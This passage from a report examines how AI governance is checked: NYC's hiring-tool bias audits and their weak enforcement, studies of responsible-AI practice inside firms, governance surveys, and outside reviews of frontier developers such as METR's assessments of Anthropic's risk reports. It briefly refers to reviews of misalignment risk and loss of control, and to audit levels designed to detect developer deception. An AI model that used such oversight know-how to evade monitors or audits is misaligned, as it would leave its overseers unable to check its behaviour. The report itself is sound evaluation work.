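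Reports were still rare more than a year after the law took effect. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Employers also didn't always meet the yearly requirement. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13, and some of those appeared to reuse 2023 data.

The earlier study found only nine low ratios out of 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, as in the earlier study, and the chances were independent, about 42% of full audits would have at least one. Both kinds of summary can mislead readers about whether a tool is biased,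 since a low ratio may reflect a handful of applicants and a large majority of good ratios may conceal a serious problem for one group. All of the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or in combination with sex.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to guess race or sex from other information, such as a name.

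Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown applicants could change the ratio. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the rate would be 95 out of 150 and the ratio would rise to about 1.27. In general, if a tool selects s of the n known members of a group and x applicants are unknown, the group's true rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x).

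On this basis, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might have been below 0.8, but they concede that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. This doesn't mean that 28% of the ratios were below 0.8, only that they could have been. But the figure is high enough that a published ratio of 0.9 isn't very reassuring when an audit has many unknown applicants.

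The audits' methods were also uneven. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. One audit used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores, so it would have given much the same result for a fair tool and a biased one. In another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Over half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which can't occur under the law's definition. This generally happened because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

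Pooling data from several employers made it hard to tell whose applicants an audit described. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to contain some of the same results. That may be legal, but a candidate reading JetBlue's report couldn't tell how many of the people in it had applied to JetBlue.

Eleven auditing firms produced the reports, and three (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) accounted for more than half. Some auditors and vendors claimed more than the figures supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free of any bias, though the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as having "passed" its own criteria, even where it lacked data on the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published report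 in which that auditor had failed a tool. That could be because its criteria were easy to meet or because clients whose tools failed didn't publish the report.

### One problem or seventeen

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Complaints work well for a law about unpaid wages, because workers notice when their pay is short, but a job candidate usually can't see whether a computer ranked her, how much weight the employer gave the ranking, or whether an audit exists. The state comptroller found that the agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to Hoodline (2026).

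The Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the agency. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

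The agency had also looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. No court or tribunal has confirmed any of them. Because all 32 companies had published audits, they were probably among the more willing to comply, and the comparison does not cover companies that had published nothing.

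The agency's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They had some excuse. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. The *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) describes the agency's method as "an education-first approach".

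The agency replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it depended on complaints because its resources were limited. With two complaints and few checks of its own, it would have little evidence of whether violations were widespread. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, seek technical advice and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations on its own initiative, or to fully investigate the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller held that the law already allows the agency to look for violations without a complaint.

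The city has since changed its attitude, at least in public. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that his strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. That November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) noted that the agency had more money, more staff and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the agency, with an online complaints portal.

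No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly reported so far. Cunningham and Witt (2026), reviewing developments in employment law that August, still cited the Comptroller's findings about gaps in enforcement.

### Fixing one weakness at a time

Suppose the retailer uses the ranking tool in New York, and the city can change only one thing.

The city could enforce the law strictly. An employer that knows its tool is covered would then be less likely to withhold a bad audit, and auditors who invented data would probably lose clients. But the retailer could still avoid an audit by changing the weight that recruiters officially give the ranking, and heavier fines would give it more reason to do so. Inspectors would have to find out how recruiters use the ranking in practice, which is much harder than checking whether a report is on a website.

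The city could instead stop letting employers decide whether the law covers them. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns candidates' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Because so many employers replied that the law didn't apply to them, this would probably do more than any other single change to make missing reports informative. An outsider who knew that the retailer used the tool could conclude from a missing report that the retailer was breaking the law. Someone would still have to enforce the law, and at present the agency might not.

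Better metrics would help reveal the problem at the retailer. If the auditor had to report figures for each employer separately and measure who got a phone call, the report would include the ratio of 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring differences at every score level, since employers choose different cut-offs, and calculating how much missing data could change the result. But an employer with a bad figure would have even more reason to keep it private, so better metrics without better enforcement could lead to fewer published reports.

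The changes therefore work best together. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the agency before they start using a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. If the law also covered every ranking tool, inspectors could compare a vendor's customer list with the register and start with the employers missing from it.

Even the present law has changed at least one employer's hiring practices. The employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. It is unclear whether its applicants are better off, because the law doesn't require employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

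## Interviews, fieldwork and surveys inside firms

Researchers would not know that one employer had stopped using automated hiring tools in New York if the employer had not told them. Most of what outsiders know about how firms carry out their own AI rules also comes from staff who agree to answer questions. Their answers mainly address the second of the four questions, whether firms follow their rules. They include things no published policy would contain, such as a developer's reason for skipping the fairness section of a form, but they depend on who agrees to talk and how candid those people are.

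### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, dating from 2019 to August 2025. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases and then followed citations until they found nothing new.

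Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review therefore mostly records what practitioners say about their jobs. It can establish that a complaint is common, but two experiments are far too few to show which remedies work.

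The participants were mostly American or European, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. The review gives two incompatible figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% and 38%. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, like the hiring vendor's ranking tool, and few concern generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pace of work may create different problems. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly judging their own field. They still seem to have been critical, since they give at least as much space to failures as to progress.

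### What has improved

In studies published before about 2022, many developers told researchers that fairness had nothing to do with their work. Those who found bias sometimes did so "by happenstance", and some employers wanted staff to respond to public scandals rather than look for problems. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe dedicated staff, routine fairness tests and standard documentation. Good documentation now counts towards some employees' performance targets. Many early interviewees had never heard of free software for measuring bias, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn, but later ones were using it and adapting it to their own products.

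Part of this change could come from a change in who gets interviewed. By 2024, researchers could find plenty of people with "responsible AI" in their job titles, who will naturally report more responsible AI work than developers in general did in 2019. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Vaast (2025), who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is only their impression.

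### What has not improved

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for responsible AI work, and more than 120 report that companies give other AI work priority over it. Over 100 report that the available rules and tools are too general for daily use. These are counts of papers that mention a problem, so they don't show what share of companies have it.

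Without training, well-meant efforts to make a model fair can fail. Suppose an engineer at the hiring vendor worries that the ranking tool favours men, so he deletes the column that records applicants' sex. Participants in one of Deng's earlier studies did much the same. But the tool can still infer sex from details such as a women's college or a long career break, and the engineer no longer has the data he needs to compare men's and women's scores. In another study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to defend their model. A reviewer who saw only the favourable results would think the model had passed a proper test, so wider use of these toolkits isn't always an improvement.

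Staff who want more time and money for this work told researchers that it helps to tell managers that a law requires it or a customer has asked for it. In two recent studies, efforts to make AI systems easier to explain gained support once customers wanted them. This fits the evidence from China that firms followed ISO 9000 more closely when their customers monitored them. If the retailer asks the hiring vendor for a fairness test, the request may help the vendor's own reviewer persuade her managers. Managers are probably hardest to persuade in start-ups, where employees said the struggle to survive left little room for such work even when they recognised its importance.

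Deng and colleagues also worry that new committees and documents could become "symbolic compliance", which satisfies a regulator without changing any product. They point to American anti-discrimination law, under which companies set up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where the companies treated employees the same as before.

### A company whose developers ignored the process

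Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, describe a technology company that had put considerable effort into responsible AI, or RAI. Its governance team wrote templates and training material, coached project teams and checked their progress. In 2023 the researchers sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also interviewed five employees.

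The data scientists largely ignored the process. One filled in a design template but skipped the parts on fairness and validation, because only the part on data sources helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its forms after the fact, solely to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

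That may be true of some projects, but this data scientist hadn't considered it. Nahar and colleagues suspect this was partly because developers had read so much news coverage of bias by race and gender that they thought these were the only issues. If a project involved neither, they overlooked privacy, safety and other kinds of unfairness.

An outside auditor of this company would find a governance team, training material and at least some completed forms. She could spot the skipped sections, and she might catch the late forms by comparing their dates with the project's. She would find it much harder to tell whether somebody had written "no concerns" without thinking. She would have a better chance by interviewing developers picked at random rather than those the governance team suggested.

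The study covered one company, which did not let the researchers record anything, so they relied on about 50 pages of notes. They observed only meetings and working sessions, and developers may have discussed risks elsewhere.

### Stories that made developers think longer

Nahar and colleagues concluded that better forms wouldn't help people who saw no reason to fill them in. They built a program that takes a description of a developer's AI system and writes short stories about harm the system could cause, making them as concrete, severe and surprising as possible. In one example, an AI system that schedules lift repairs keeps delaying maintenance on one lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one employee who depends on that lift, because of a disability, is trapped inside for hours.

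They tested the program on 29 practitioners recruited online rather than at the company they had observed. Each participant first listed possible harms from one of their own projects without any stories, using questions from Microsoft's assessment guide. Participants then answered a second set of questions with either the program's stories or plainer ones that an AI model had written from a simple prompt.

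| | Plain stories | Striking stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The two kinds of story were about equally long, so reading time probably doesn't explain the difference. Practice doesn't explain it either, since both groups did the task without stories first.

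However, a researcher was present and the participants were thinking aloud, so they may have tried harder than they would in their usual work. The program also picks stories for their severity, so a developer who has just read about a trapped colleague might pay less attention to a less dramatic but more likely fault, such as a small difference between men's and women's scores.

The follow-up evidence is thin. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read the striking stories described changes to their work, such as stricter checks on training data, while the other three had changed nothing yet. Nobody checked whether any of the products became fairer. The company whose developers had ignored the forms was not part of the trial, so it is unknown whether stories would work there, especially after developers had read twenty of them.

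### Launch dates, targets and reorganisations

Enthusiastic staff can also achieve little. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at large technology and consulting firms. Most found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they ran into trouble when their advice threatened a launch date.

Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would mean a delay. Unlike the reviewer at the hiring vendor, the ethics staff generally could not block a release and had to rely on persuasion. Several said that a compulsory review early in a product's design would have prevented much of the conflict. Microsoft's system, with its questionnaire before release, seems intended to provide something like this.

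Numerical targets were another obstacle. Companies judged product teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, and expected ethics staff to justify their proposals in the same way. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged said his team had to prove that inaction would cost more money than slowing things down, and that he never saw proof that strong. Engineers who tried a fairness toolkit asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, but often there was no agreed answer.

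Some companies have closed their ethics teams, but a reorganisation that keeps the team can still undo much of its work, because staff without formal power depend on knowing the right people. One intern had three bosses in three months. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. This approach would suit a tool that ranks good older applicants too low, since correcting the rankings also improves the tool. It is less likely to work when the fairer version would reduce sales.

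Another interviewee quit because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues conclude that companies leave individuals to bear risks that the organisation should carry. They also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented.

Product managers might describe this differently, and only four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning without an ethics role. The researchers had approached more than 150 people, many of whom refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. It is hard to know which way this skews the results, because people with grievances may have been more willing to talk, but those with the worst experiences may have had the most to lose. The interviews are also several years old. Deng and colleagues found that more companies now have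 dedicated staff, though studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe these teams as short of people and time.

### A company that adopted ISO/IEC 42001

Research on how firms adopt the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 is still scarce. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes one case, at the logistics company TVS SCS UK, which built an AI assistant called Sidekick for its staff. The company matched the standard's requirements to its existing ISO/IEC 27001 information security system and reused that system's procedures for data management and cybersecurity. It also set up measures for monitoring the assistant, started a library of AI research and planned regular feedback interviews with users.

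Reusing existing procedures makes adoption cheaper, but an information security system is designed to protect a company's data and does little to show how an AI system affects people outside the company. A firm that relies heavily on reuse is therefore most likely to fall short on the impact assessment. TVS SCS UK focused its feedback interviews on groups whose use of AI could benefit the company most. That makes sense for an office assistant, but the hiring vendor would need to hear from rejected candidates.

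The most recent interviews suggest that many companies' programmes are still patchy. Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine practitioners for *Beyond the Algorithm*, and they described their employers' fairness programmes as fragmented and often disconnected from how people design AI systems. Several wanted an outside standard, such as the EU's AI Act, to define what fairness required of them. Nine people can't represent a whole industry, but their complaints closely resemble those in the larger review.

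### How many firms have rules, and how many check

Surveys can estimate how many firms have a rule, while interviews can explain why it fails in one of them. *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), from the professional association ISACA, covers people in IT audit, security, privacy and related jobs. It reports that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. Another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none. Stanford's AI Index put the share of businesses without responsible AI policies much lower, at 11%, but its survey covered different people and a different kind of policy.

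Committees appear to be about as common as comprehensive policies. According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report Infographic 2025* (2025), 39% of organisations had an AI governance committee. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, published the underlying survey jointly with Credo AI, which sells governance software. ISACA sells AI courses and credentials. All three benefit if companies decide they need more governance, so they have some reason to emphasise gaps.

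The figures for checks are mostly lower. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, which uses the same poll, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down an AI system and tested it regularly. In ISACA's (2026) preview of the results, 18% said their organisation required staff to disclose when they had used AI to produce a piece of work and enforced this rule, while 20% said it had the rule but did not enforce it consistently. *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), by the security advisory company IANS Research, found that 60% of organisations kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audited their inventory.

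Two Australian surveys give more detail, but their results differ. The *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), by the research company Fifth Quadrant, surveyed 418 people who make decisions about AI at organisations with at least 20 employees. They were recruited through a commercial online panel in April and May 2025, and the Australian government sponsored the work. The survey asked whether their organisations had done any of 45 listed practices. A third of respondents reported a risk or governance committee, and about as many reported regular, rigorous testing. The most common practice, reported by nearly half, was keeping comprehensive documentation of how they developed their AI.

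Almost 250 organisations later filled in an online version themselves in return for a tailored report. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that 45% of them had a committee. Only 20% had robust processes for detecting problems in live systems, including "drift", the gradual decline in a model's performance as conditions change.

| Survey | Rule, body or record | Check |
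|---|---|---|
| ISACA | 38% have a comprehensive AI policy | 12% regularly test a documented shutdown process |
| ISACA | 38% require staff to disclose AI use | 18% enforce the requirement |
| IANS Research | 60% keep a register of approved AI tools | 23% periodically audit their inventory |
| Fifth Quadrant, online panel | 33% have a committee | 34% regularly test their AI models |
| Fifth Quadrant, self-assessment | 45% have a committee | 20% have robust processes to detect problems in live systems |

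The disclosure figures are the most informative because the same people answered one question about both a rule and its enforcement. Fewer than half of the organisations with the rule consistently enforced it. The other pairs of figures compare different activities. For example, a company may have a policy on employees' use of chatbots but run no AI system that would justify a shutdown drill.

Fifth Quadrant's two samples had almost the same average score, 43 and 44 out of 100, which it takes as a sign that 44 is a fair estimate for the whole country. But the samples differed in which practices were common. Committees were no more common than testing in the panel, and more than twice as common as monitoring in the self-assessment. This may be because organisations with a committee were more likely to seek out a self-assessment, or because people who want useful feedback judge themselves more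 strictly than panel members do. The panel rated its own ability to build responsible AI at 7.4 out of 10, while the organisations in the self-assessment rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9.

The score also mixes plans with achievements. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has carried out and one for each one it plans. If it planned all 45 practices and had carried out none, it would score 50 out of 100 and be placed in the second-highest group, which Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing".

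### What a "yes" can establish

When survey respondents say their company has a committee, that is fairly good evidence that it exists, because this is easy for them to know. But respondents may not know even simple facts about their organisation. In ISACA's poll, 39% didn't know whether theirs had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

Questions about "rigorous" testing or "robust" monitoring are harder to answer accurately, because respondents have to decide what those words mean. Suppose 20% of firms monitor their AI systems properly and all of them say so. If one in six of the other firms also says yes, the survey result will be 33%. A gap between two surveys, or between the reported rates of committees and checks within one survey, could therefore come partly from respondents overstating what their firms do.

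The question about standards has a similar problem. In the 2025 panel, 36% said their organisation had the ISO standard for AI management systems "in place". A firm that had only bought the standard and borrowed a few ideas from it could give the same answer, so this figure is not a count of certificates. Of the lowest-scoring organisations, 81% said they had some AI standard or guideline in place, although they had carried out on average only four or five of the 45 practices.

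The gap between confidence and practice also depends on which practice is compared. Fifth Quadrant reports that 58% of the panel were highly confident about human oversight, but only 23% had specific measures for overseeing systems that learn or act on their own, a gap of 35 points. However, 37% had a way for a person to intervene in critical AI decisions, which is arguably closer to the subject of the confidence question and gives a gap of 21 points.

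True answers can mislead as well. The company that Nahar and colleagues observed could have truthfully reported that it had a governance team, training and completed assessments. In Ali and colleagues' interviews, a director who didn't work on ethics said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that such problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The director may have been sincere, since he was unlikely to see many failed fairness tests if he never asked for any.

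Recruitment adds another distortion. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), an interview study about data quality under European law, recruited participants through professional networks and AI events. This is a normal way to reach busy specialists, but people who think the rules are a waste of time are less likely to volunteer. Nahar and colleagues tried to avoid this by advertising their experiment as a study of how practitioners evaluate AI models in general, but still only two participants openly dismissed responsible AI.

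More specific questions can reduce these problems. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) asked practitioners to answer most questions about one system they had worked on, so that they would report experience rather than ideals. A survey of hiring vendors could ask how many of their last twelve releases had a fairness report dated before the release. A vendor could still lie, but an honest one would have to check its records, and an auditor could later ask to see the reports.

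## Outside reviews of frontier developers

A few frontier developers now let outsiders see records that they would never publish. This access is needed because the developers write and apply their own safety policies. Anthropic, for example, sets its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether they have crossed one. Crossing a threshold can mean expensive safeguards or a delay, so the company has an incentive to interpret ambiguous evidence as showing that a model hasn't crossed it. The company may well judge such evidence fairly, but outsiders can't tell from the published policy alone.

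These reviews are much less standardised than certification. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor works from a published list of requirements, and an accreditation authority may have checked her employer's competence. A reviewer of a frontier developer has no agreed standard for measuring catastrophic risk or for deciding how much of it is acceptable, and no authority accredits the reviewers. The developer decides what the reviewer sees, and readers have to judge how much weight the reviewer's written opinion deserves.

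Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for developers not to publish more themselves. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

### What a full audit would cover

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a review closer to a financial audit. An auditor with secure access to confidential information would verify the developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison matters because a developer that claims very little could easily pass a check of its claims alone.

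The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI system; theft of models or users' data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI. The auditor would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. A test of a released product would miss a dangerous model that only the company's own staff use, or a model that a thief could copy before release.

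To do this, the auditor would need access to the inner workings of models, the training process, records of how the company divides its computing power, governance records and staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those change. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, normally lasts three years.

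### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Trust in the company | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular AI system | Heavy reliance on information it provides | Yes, as the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information | Less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
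| AAL-3 | The company's systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Little | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | All of these, thoroughly enough to rule out serious deception | No reliance on its honesty | Not yet |

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its staff never use a new model before the company has tested it for dangerous abilities. At AAL-1, the auditor might test the latest model herself and read the developer's list of models, which gives the dates of each model's tests and first use. She could spot a wrong date, but not a model missing from the list.

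At AAL-2, she could also interview engineers and compare the list with records of computing power. A large training run with no matching model would give her reason to question the list, but the developer would still supply the records. At AAL-3, she might take logs directly from the developer's systems instead of accepting extracts. At AAL-4, the developer couldn't hide the model even by forging its logs, perhaps because tamper-resistant hardware had recorded every large training run.

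Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for those closest to the state of the art. The top two levels still need research and pilot projects. This limits what audits can establish for now, because a developer determined to lie might pass at either of the feasible levels. After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, acknowledged that its own practices at the time would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

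### Paying the auditors and keeping them independent

Under the proposal, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company under audit. One model is the Gujarat trial, in which auditors were assigned to companies and paid from a common pool.

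They also want an "auditor of auditors", similar to the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

Many of the paper's 48 contributors work for organizations that could gain work, funding or influence if governments adopted the proposal. Three work at METR and two at the certifier AIUC. Others work at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI audits. But these contributors are also among the few people who have tried to do such work, and they are asking for a body that could discipline them. The paper notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

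### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year's work for one person on a single question at a single company. An audit of all four kinds of risk would take far more work. A large developer could easily afford one, but a small developer might not be able to.

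A shortage of experts may limit outside reviews more than a shortage of money. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. Training or hiring experts who understand frontier models takes longer than raising money, and AI companies compete for the same people. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that expanding auditing rapidly could lower its quality.

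Secrecy is harder to solve, because if an auditor can't publish the evidence, the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues against relying on auditors in this way while the science is so immature. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She would rather investigators published as much evidence as possible, so that other companies could copy what works, outside scientists could disagree, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

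This is a strong objection to a general verdict that a developer is "safe". It applies less to factual claims, such as a company's claim that it tested a model before its staff used it, because an auditor can check those without a theory of catastrophic risk.

### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic has repeatedly asked METR to review parts of its risk reports. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its current models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in a review published in May, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. The survey's sample was too small, and one missing answer had been counted as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion largely because its own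 tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

An outsider who had read only the original report might have noticed the small sample, but probably not the miscounted answer. Anthropic's case also relied on unpublished research tests and on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of the unpublished evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report.

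The terms vary between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but if it had vetoed the review, the public might never have known that the review existed.

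Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff received access similar to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The company has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

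Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

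METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that AI companies provide access and free use of their models. METR therefore doesn't have the auditor's usual fear of losing a fee, but it still has reason to fear losing access, which an organisation that studies frontier models needs just as much. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

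### The November assessment

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the earlier one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the team was not unanimous.

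The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not about which models to include or how to build the index. METR got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices.

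The estimated speedup depends on the earlier rate as much as the recent one. To use invented figures, if scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, progress became 1.9 times as fast. But if the earlier period was unusually slow for Anthropic and its normal pace was 14 points a year, the later pace is only about 1.4 times normal. METR lists a slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. Its estimate was 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

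METR guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and called this judgement very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the figure doesn't necessarily contradict a twofold gain, because models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms, and researchers work only on the algorithms.

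In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of progress means an 81-fold gain in a year instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in a simple economic model that Cotra uses, and experiments don't speed up, researchers must work nine times as fast (3²) for algorithms to improve three times as fast.

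### What the August report left out

In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the company's own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to that threshold among the policy changes since the previous report, so METR was judging Anthropic against a threshold the company had recently changed.

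According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

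The public wording of Anthropic's Risk Report was consistent with the company's best estimate but understated the acceleration, because readers couldn't know how close the estimate was to the threshold or how unsure the company was. Only someone who had read both the public and non-public versions could have discovered the understatement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

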